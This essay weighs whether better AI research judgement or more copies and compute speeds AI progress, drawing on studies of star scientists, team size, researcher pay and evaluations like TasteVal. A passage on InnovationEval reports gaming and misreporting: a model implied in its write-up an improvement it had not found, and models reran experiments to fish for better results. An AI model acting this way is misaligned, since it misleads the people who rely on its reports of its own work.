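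Citations also depend partly on fame. The sociologist Robert Merton described the "Matthew effect" in 1968: when a famous scientist and an unknown one do similar work, the famous one gets most of the credit. That credit brings grants and students, which lead to more papers and more credit. This process alone can make output very unequal among people who started out equally able. Copies of a model have no careers, and a developer can give each of them the same compute, so the part of human inequality that comes from accumulated advantage is not evidence of how valuable a better model would be.

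### When leading scientists disappear

A better test is to see what happens to other scientists when a star is gone. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. The 112 came from an elite of about 10,000, roughly 5% of the profession. The economists compared these collaborators with similar scientists whose star co-authors had not died. They counted each scientist's papers, giving more weight to those in more frequently cited journals.

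After a star's death, the collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8%. The drop became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Each star had an average of 47 collaborators in the data, so the total loss was about the normal output of two to four collaborators, plus whatever the star would have written.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the loss was greater when the star's work was heavily cited. It was not greater when the star had sat on grant panels or controlled a lot of funding, which suggests that helping co-authors get money was not the star's main contribution. The loss was also larger for collaborators who worked on similar problems, reaching about 12% for the quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out every kind of favour,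 such as influence with journal editors.

If that is right, counting only a better copy's own output would undervalue it, because other copies and people can also use its ideas. But each death removed one excellent scientist from a network of very good ones, and nobody tested whether ten ordinary scientists could fill the gap. That experiment would bear most directly on S and M.

The rest of the star's field reacted differently from the collaborators. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), studied the narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working when they died. Compared with similar subfields, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Collaborators had previously written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although that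 estimate is imprecise.

The newcomers came mostly from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer science and mostly did not cite the star. Their extra papers were disproportionately among the most cited. The economists found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's close colleagues controlled funding or publication.

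This is evidence against the idea that a field stalls without its best researcher, but it isn't evidence that the field was better off, because the totals leave out the star's own papers before and after the death. It also doesn't favour sheer numbers, because the newcomers brought a different approach and M's extra copies would not. Copies are unlikely to hold back out of deference to one another, but if outsiders matter this much, both S and M would need to find them among people or other models.

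*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings, which seems closer to the choice between good researchers and plentiful resources. It measures how German science was affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, which began in 1933, and by the bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientific staff lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage was long-lasting. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded.

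If brains stand for model quality and buildings for chips, this result gives S only limited support. The dismissals removed people as well as talent, so the study measures the effects of number and quality together. The buildings also mattered less in the long run because universities could rebuild them, while a developer under export controls cannot simply replace the chips it lacks. German scientists in the 1930s also needed much less equipment than AI researchers do today.

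More recent evidence shows how much equipment can matter. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2021) reported on a study of scientists who lost equipment in explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, while those who lost specialised equipment, built up over years for a particular purpose, suffered a large and lasting fall in output. An AI laboratory's curated data, test suites and training software resemble specialised equipment, so a company with a long record of experiments may have an advantage that neither chips nor a better model can quickly replace.

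### Talent before reputation

A scientist's death removes their laboratory, students and reputation as well as their ability, so to isolate the effect of ability, it helps to have a measure from before their career began. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where secondary-school students from around the world attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. They followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians.

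Among competitors from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. A ten-point difference compounds to about 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Everyone in the sample was already exceptional, so small differences in ability seem to matter even near the top. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

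Gold medallists outperformed other mathematicians by much more in the greatest achievements than in ordinary publications and citations. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who had doctorates in mathematics with 9,049 people who had doctorates from the ten leading departments. The gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

Graduates of the leading departments outnumbered the gold medallists by about 62 to 1. If each graduate had a fiftieth of a gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal, the graduates would still win about a quarter more medals in total. By this rough comparison, a large enough group of very good mathematicians can match a small group of outstanding ones even on the hardest work, but M's ten-to-one advantage over S would be far too small. In the apple-picking model, the graduates' chance of finding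 the hardest improvements is small but not zero.

The fifty-to-one ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The Fields committee awards at most four medals every four years, so a mathematician who is slightly better than a rival may get a medal while the rival gets nothing. Only about 0.2% of the Olympiad participants, or about nine people, won a Fields Medal. High scores may also have helped participants get into good universities, and Agarwal and Gaule could not test directly whether the scores themselves helped. *Finding Young Einsteins*, a newer study of science Olympiads by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, also found that teenage competitions are a strong signal of later scientific achievement, so the pattern extends beyond mathematics.

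Olympiad problems have known solutions and take hours, whereas a researcher has to choose the problem and may spend years on it. Olympiad scores still predicted research success among people, but people's problem-solving ability and research taste may develop together. Training a model heavily on problems with checkable answers can improve its problem-solving much more than its taste. A model that scores as well as a gold medallist may therefore be less likely than the medallist to succeed in research.

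In the same data, participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than people with the same score from rich countries. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule could not identify the cause, which might be weaker universities, less money or the appeal of better-paid work. A lack of resources could hold back S too, because a better model with too little compute for experiments may achieve less than its ability would allow.

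### Small teams and large ones

The studies of star scientists concern individuals, but S and M would both run teams. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams' work got somewhat more citations, but small teams' work was more likely to send a field in a new direction.

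Their measure of a new direction is the disruption index. For any paper, *F* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The disruption score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it built on. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, and 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. The main exceptions were engineering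 and computing, which includes AI research. Many researchers in these fields publish at conferences that the database did not cover.

Later researchers have disputed the result because the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose one paper has three references and another has sixty. Anyone who cites the paper with sixty is much more likely to also cite at least one of its references, which raises *B*. More papers will also cite some of those sixty references without citing the paper itself, which raises *R* and pulls the score towards zero. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so their papers would score lower even if they were equally original.

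In 2024 Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli controlled for reference lists and citation counts and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this finding but traced it to counting only the first five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They argued that small teams' best work often takes a decade to get noticed.

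Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reached the opposite conclusion from about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as long as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty. They also devised a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, the new index ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old one. On the new index, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

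The new index has its own weakness, because it rises with a paper's citation count. Suppose 500 papers cite a reference, and a tenth of the papers citing a newer paper also cite that reference. The newer paper scores about 0.02 against the reference if it has 10 citations, and about 0.57 if it has 1,000. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and large teams' papers have more than average, so the new index may partly measure popularity. Huang and Xie also warn that their results don't show what adding an author would do. Larger teams may have more money or choose different topics.

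The small-team advantage is now too uncertain to matter much when comparing S with M. Even if it were real, M could split 10,000 copies into 2,000 teams of five. Evans similarly advises funders in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. M can run more of these efforts than S.

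However, the advice depends on the bets being different, and if identical copies start from the same information, many of the 2,000 teams may choose the same idea. Besides training copies to differ, M could assign the teams different problems or give them different starting evidence.

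## How much better are the best AI researchers than typical ones?

Nobody has tracked AI researchers' careers the way economists have tracked those of life scientists and mathematicians. The evidence on how far ahead the best are comes from a survey of eight people, a few interviews, forecasters' estimates and researchers' pay. Much of it is guesswork, but it concerns the right kind of research, in which people have many ideas and too few chips to test them all.

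### A survey of eight people

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superhuman. The scenario's timeline depended partly on how much faster research goes with better researchers. To estimate this for *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025.

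Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how much faster research would go "if everyone in your company was as good as the best" than if everyone was as good as the company's median employee. This wording is their paraphrase of the question, and they don't give the original. The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. For research taste alone, excluding engineering, the median was 3.25 times.

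Discussions of the survey also use a figure of 2.5 times, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate rather than a survey result. It is how much faster research at a real company would go if all its staff became as good as its best. A real company already employs its best researchers, so its speed should fall between those of the all-median and all-best companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed two equal speedups, with research going 2.5 times as fast in the real company as in the all-median one, and 2.5 times as fast again in the all-best one, for a total of 6.25 times. Their 90% range for the second speedup is 1.25 to 5 times.

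All copies of an AI model are equally good, so 6.25 is the better guide for comparing copies that match a company's median researcher with copies that match its best. The figure of 2.5 applies to a company that raises its current staff, who vary in ability, to the level of its best researcher.

If the company instead replaced its staff with copies of that researcher, it would also lose the variety of a human staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this loss would multiply the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. At a multiplier of about 0.5, near the middle of that range, most of the gain would disappear (2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). Developers S and M would both run copies of a single model, so the loss should affect them about equally.

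"Typical" is a high standard here. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. Multiplying that by 3.25 would give the company's best researcher roughly 10 to 30 times the taste of the median researcher worldwide. If M's model resembled an average AI researcher rather than an average OpenAI employee, S's advantage could be much larger than the survey suggests.

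Kokotajlo and Lifland relied heavily on these eight answers. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so they squared 3.25 to get about 10 and raised their estimate of how much AI would speed up research from 25 times to 250 times. But the eight respondents were friends of people who expect very fast AI progress, and may have shared that expectation. Probably none of them has seen a company where everyone is as good as its best people.

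### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since built a fuller simulation, the AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They separate coding, which includes setting up and running experiments, from research taste. They say that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained why the model separates coding labour from taste. If a company had unlimited coding labour but today's taste and experiment compute, Lifland thought the model would predict research going at most about 15 times as fast. Taste also has a limit, but Lifland expects it to be much further away. By the model's definition, a researcher with five times the taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute.

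The model assumes that taste among human researchers has a log-normal distribution, so each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1. Lifland originally gave a top researcher, meaning one better than 99.9% of the others, a taste of 3.7. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so someone *z* standard deviations above the median has a taste of

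*T* = 3.7^(*z*/3.1).

Each standard deviation therefore raises taste by about half.

| Standard deviations above the median | Research taste |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 (top human researcher) | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 51 |

The last two rows go beyond any human, and it is uncertain whether the pattern continues that far. The developers support the formula with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation near the top of the human range multiplies taste by about as much as one lower down. This agrees with the formula within the human range, but 12 opinions are weak evidence, and they are no evidence about minds beyond that range. The developers also cap taste, so in the full model it eventually grows more slowly than in the table.

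The developers published new settings in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update: uplift and revenue* (August 2026). Lifland raised the ratio between a top and a median researcher from 3.7 to 4 because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo was already using 4, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, chose 4.35. The three work together and share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single estimate.

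The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. To reflect diminishing returns, it raises coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65 by default. M has ten times as many copies as S and five times as much experiment compute. These advantages shrink to factors of about 3.2 (10^0.5) and 2.8 (5^0.65), so M's throughput is about three times S's. If S and M code equally well, S needs about three times M's taste to progress as fast as M, which is a little less than the difference between a median human researcher and a top one.

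The model is less convincing for a staff of mixed ability, because it uses the average taste of everyone in the company. In a company of 1,000 people, average taste is about 1.09, and losing the best person, whose taste is 3.7, would lower it by only about 0.25%. Critics object that the few best researchers set the direction for everyone else and should count for much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier estimate also implies that the best should count for more. They supposed that a real company was 2.5 times as productive as one staffed entirely by people of median ability, counting engineering as well as taste, while averaging makes the real company's taste only 9% better.

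The developers largely accept the objection. They had meant to replace the average but ran out of time, and they think a more faithful version would need to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. The average causes no error for identical copies, because they all have the same taste. But if a few people can set the direction for everyone, M could reduce its disadvantage by having its best human researchers choose the experiments. That would work only while those researchers could keep up with the decisions M's copies needed.

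### What pay reveals

Companies pay far more for the researchers they judge to be the best. Epoch AI, in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), put annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for most researchers at leading companies and more than $30 million for a few stars. These figures are rough, and those for the stars come from news reports.

The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay, so a star who earns thirty times as much as a colleague need not be thirty times as good. It occurs when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers can't easily make up for lower quality with greater quantity. For example, Usain Bolt won the Olympic 100 metres in 2012 by 0.12 seconds but received far more attention than the runner-up, and no number of slightly slower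 sprinters could have replaced him.

Epoch AI argues that AI researchers meet both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach hundreds of millions of users, and a laboratory short of compute can't run every experiment a larger staff might propose. Suppose a company's models earn $10 billion a year, and hiring one researcher instead of the next-best candidate would raise that by 1%. The company would gain $100 million a year, so it could afford to pay the better researcher tens of millions more for a very small advantage.

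Pay can also be high for reasons unrelated to research ability. Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer hasn't run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay heavily for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch AI adds that companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. So researchers whose pay differs a hundredfold could differ much less in ability, perhaps only twofold.

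Pay is better evidence of whether companies think quantity can replace quality. For the price of one $30 million researcher, a company could hire thirty at $1 million each. If it hires the one, it evidently doesn't expect the thirty to be worth as much, at least after paying for the compute their experiments would need. This gives some support to S, though part of what the company buys may be secrets or management. M's copies would cost much less than human researchers, but they would need compute for experiments too.

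### Ten experiments

Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Although the star is only 50% better, no number of very good researchers would find the third insight, because the laboratory can still run only ten experiments and each new hire would find the same two insights.

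This works only if the very good researchers all find the same things. Suppose instead that each of the ten experiments has a lesson, and each very good researcher notices two of the lessons at random. Two of these researchers would then notice 3.6 lessons between them on average (10 × (1 − 0.8²)), more than the star. A human team probably falls between these cases. Copies of a model are closer to Epoch AI's version because they share blind spots.

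In this example, S's better judgement easily makes up for M's extra copies, but not for its extra compute. If S has ten slots, M has fifty. At two insights for every ten experiments, M finds ten while S finds three, and M would need only fifteen slots to match S. S could still make more progress if its third insight was worth more than all of M's, or if M's other forty experiments were much less promising than its first ten.

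One AI researcher interviewed by Forethought thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law. If so, being able to pick out the few most valuable experiments could be worth more than being able to run many more.

### What would researchers do with unlimited help?

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered an imaginary company in March 2024. Thirty AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the employee's skills but thinks thirty times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Its compute for experiments and training grows no faster than before.

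Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. They thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another expected sixty years of progress to take three. One of the five also doubted that extra workers would always help, since having to review each other's code might create more work.

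The copies in this scenario are no better than the people they replace, so these estimates are about number and speed. But the interviewers also asked what the company would gain if the copies used their extra time to design better experiments. The answers give some idea of how much a project could gain from better judgement. Two of the five expected the experimental part of a project to go only 10 to 15% faster. Two others expected it to go at least twice as fast, and up to four or five times as fast. The fifth expected a smaller boost than removing every bug would give.

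One sceptic said that nearly optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argument for small gains was that noisy experimental results limit how well anyone can choose what to try next. If so, S's better judgement might soon stop helping. In favour of larger gains, one researcher suggested that AI systems could review the entire research literature, which no person can do. M's copies could read it too, though perhaps with less understanding.

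The eight people in the AI 2027 survey thought better researchers alone could make research 6.25 times as fast. That is within the range Forethought's five respondents gave for the effect of 900 times as much labour, which suggests that researcher quality matters a lot when compute is scarce. The comparison is loose because the five were estimating overall AI progress, which comes partly from growing compute rather than research. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and says they best represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

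### Does engineering matter as much?

Some people who follow AI labs closely think research taste gets too much credit. They argue that many researchers have good enough taste, and that carrying out ideas quickly and correctly matters at least as much as choosing them. They point out that AI companies seem to want fast, capable engineers about as much as they want research scientists.

Good engineering also makes scarce compute go further. An engineer can catch a bug before it ruins a run, stop a failed experiment early or rewrite code so that the same test needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland put great weight on taste, but still guessed that a huge supply of superhuman coders would make research about five times as fast, even with people choosing the experiments. If taste accounts for a factor of 3.25 out of the 6.25 in their survey, other skills such as engineering account for the remaining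 factor of about 1.9.

Those who favour taste reply that methods that work in small tests often fail in large models, while some other methods work only in large ones. Someone therefore has to decide which ideas to test in an expensive run, often on poor evidence, and a bad choice can waste millions of dollars of compute. Running ten times as many small tests may do little to improve that decision. They add that AI companies have plenty of money, so if engineering were the main constraint, the companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it. Their opponents answer that no company can hire engineers who work ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing.

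M's many copies are better suited to coding than to judgement, because coding tasks are easier to divide up and check. The more of AI research that consists of engineering, the more M gains from its extra copies. But this advantage lasts only until M has as much coding labour as its experiments can use. S has a fifth of the experiment compute, so it needs fewer coders to supply all the coding its experiments can use.

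## How good is the research judgement of current models, and what is it worth in compute?

Estimates of how much human researchers differ in taste rest mostly on opinion, but *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research (2026), measures taste directly in AI models. It tests how well 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 design experiments and learn from the results, and expresses their performance in chip time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Model supported the design, so *TasteVal* is not a fully independent check on these forecasters' views.

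### Separating judgement from coding

A good idea can fail because of bad code, so Jaffe and Sherburn split each project between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, reads the task, decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder gives advice.

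Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task they did not use. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, although the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, which pages to throw out and what order to put the rest in.

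Each run has 40 hours of computing on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and a limit of 120 hours of ordinary time. The Researcher's own thinking does not count towards the 40 hours. After each experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set that it never sees.

Twenty-four people with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried the same tasks with the same Coder. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline against which a model's average run is compared.

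The split between Researcher and Coder could in principle hurt a model's results, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It did about as well as it had with a separate Coder, and cost half as much.

### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times less experiment compute a researcher needs than a reference researcher to reach the same result. In TasteVal the reference is the best expert on each task:

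compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours, at the same score.

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1 after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is then 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model ends at 0.5 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.5 after 4 hours, the weaker model's multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

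They average the results with a geometric mean, so that a multiplier of 2 on one task and ½ on another cancel out. Direct comparison with the expert is unreliable for models much weaker or stronger than the expert. A very weak model may never reach the expert's first score, and the multiplier does not measure what a very strong model achieves beyond the expert's last score. They therefore compare early models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units.

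The table gives the multipliers for some of the models and their final scores after the full 40 hours. A score of 0 matches a deliberately naive solution, and 1 matches the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
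| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert | 1 | – | 1 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The best expert would have needed an estimated three chip hours to achieve what o1, an OpenAI model, achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 needs less than half the expert's compute, and even at the low end of the interval for that comparison, it needs less than the expert. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

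The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies between them by orders of magnitude. The errors mostly affect all models in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

### Why final scores rise more slowly

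Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right because research progress is usually fast at first and then slows. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.5 after 4 hours, 0.9 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that ends at 0.9 has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5. If its successor ends at 1, the final score rises by only 11% but the multiplier doubles, because the expert took another 20 hours to get from 0.9 to 1.

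The real results follow the same pattern. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% and the multiplier by a factor of 2.7.

Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from the way the experts' progress slowed over time, not from models improving faster. Weak models end at scores that the experts reached early, while they were still improving quickly. Once models get close to the experts' final scores, the same gain in score saves many more hours. The recent doubling time gets longer when Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, which fits this explanation. But the acceleration could also be real. Their test for a break in the final scores also put the most likely date in December 2025, although the result was not statistically significant.

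Another experiment points to steadier improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. Newer models predict better, and have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of it until 2030.

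The compute multiplier has grown faster than the final score, and it is the part of Developer S's advantage that Developer M can try to match with more chips. It measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. The final score is closer to the apple-picking model's reach, which more chips do not raise. It is an imperfect measure of reach, since a run stops after 40 hours even if the model could still improve its result.

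Forecasts are sensitive to which trend they use. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent rate into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for experiments far larger than theirs, and that the parts of taste they did not measure improve just as fast.

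### What one generation is worth

In a different experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn compared two Anthropic models on the same four tasks. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 1.12 and Opus 4.5 had 0.14, so the newer model needed about an eighth of the experiment compute to make the same progress. Across all eight tasks, it needed closer to an eleventh.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0 are only loosely "one generation" apart, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between them. Opus 5.0 also ran at its highest thinking setting, while Opus 4.5 had a limited thinking budget. This difference in thinking probably explains only part of the gap, because even at its lowest setting Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58, nearly five times that of Opus 4.5. However, Jaffe and Sherburn compared settings on only six tasks.

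Taken at face value, an eightfold saving would more than offset M's fivefold advantage in experiment compute. If the trend since December 2025 holds, S would need a lead of about seven months (four to twelve, given the uncertainty in the trend) to be five times as efficient as M. That is less than the fourteen months S would need to match M's effective training compute through better algorithms alone.

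However, TasteVal measures serial compute, meaning one experiment after another on a single chip. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half as many chips. Later experiments depend on earlier results, so five chips will not necessarily let M finish a 40-hour chain of experiments in eight hours. This would make S's advantage larger than the simple comparison suggests. But real laboratories run many experiments at once, so M could also make progress by trying several directions in parallel, and TasteVal does not test the value of better judgement in that setting.

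### What more thinking buys

S could also spend some of its inference compute on longer thinking. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with the amount it thought across the low, medium and maximum settings. Jaffe and Sherburn then went beyond the maximum setting by making the Researcher keep working while it waited for results, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

With more thinking than at the ordinary maximum setting, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, for 53% more total cost. That gain is worth about six weeks of progress on the recent trend, but the interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Any gain could have come from changes seen in the transcripts. With more thinking, Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, decided in advance what would make it stop a run,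 and searched the literature more widely.

Whether this is good value depends on the size of the experiments. Forty hours on one H100 cost only $100 at Jaffe and Sherburn's prices, and the models accounted for most of the cost of a run. Saving a quarter of the chip time would save $25, which would not pay for much extra thinking. If each experiment used a thousand chips, the same thinking would be a small part of the cost, and even a modest saving in experiments could cover it.

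S could instead use a better model. Thinking can make up for some of the difference between models, but Opus 5.0 with the extra thinking cost 42% more than Opus 5.5 to do about as well.

### A clear score on a single chip

Each of the eight tasks has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. Frontier researchers rarely have a measure of progress this quick and reliable, and often have to invent their own.

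To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, so the two Opus models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not try the harder version, and their results might have fallen as much. Opus 5.0's multiplier was still about nine times Opus 4.5's, so a better model may be just as valuable when the target is unclear.

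The tasks also do not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- known recipes with adjusted settings
- new combinations of known methods
- known methods with a changed part
- methods with an invented part that does not exist in the literature

None of the 540 contained an invented part, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. This limits what TasteVal can show, but it isn't evidence that people are more inventive than models, because none of the experts' submissions contained an invented part either. Most of their submissions (72%) were new combinations. With 40 hours on one chip, both people and models did best by combining what others had discovered.

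The experts did have better statistical habits. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model with a multiplier of 1.72, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Better statistical practice might therefore make current models more efficient even if their ideas don't improve.

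### Research that calls for something new

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two models had to rediscover the gains from a method that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in a TasteVal run, and no internet access.

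GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's improvement after accounting for how much its method slowed down training, or 35% without that adjustment. It also seems to have relied on existing methods. Fable 5 found no improvement but implied in its write-up that it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

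Epoch AI later tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Both models already knew the method, so a lack of ideas can't explain their failures. Some of what looks like poor taste in these tests is difficulty making a good idea work and knowing when to persist with it.

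This is one method in one area. Human researchers might also struggle to rediscover a particular advance on demand, and Owen and Bye do not report a human baseline.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used real research questions instead. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before the papers were public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus GPU time, to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original researchers then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without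 seeing their answer.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One reviewer said the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

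AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and extra checks when they needed a different approach. They left more than half of their model budgets unspent, so more compute would probably not have fixed the papers.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. It found better data, but it used up its budget in just over two days. Most of the budget went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the most promising one properly.

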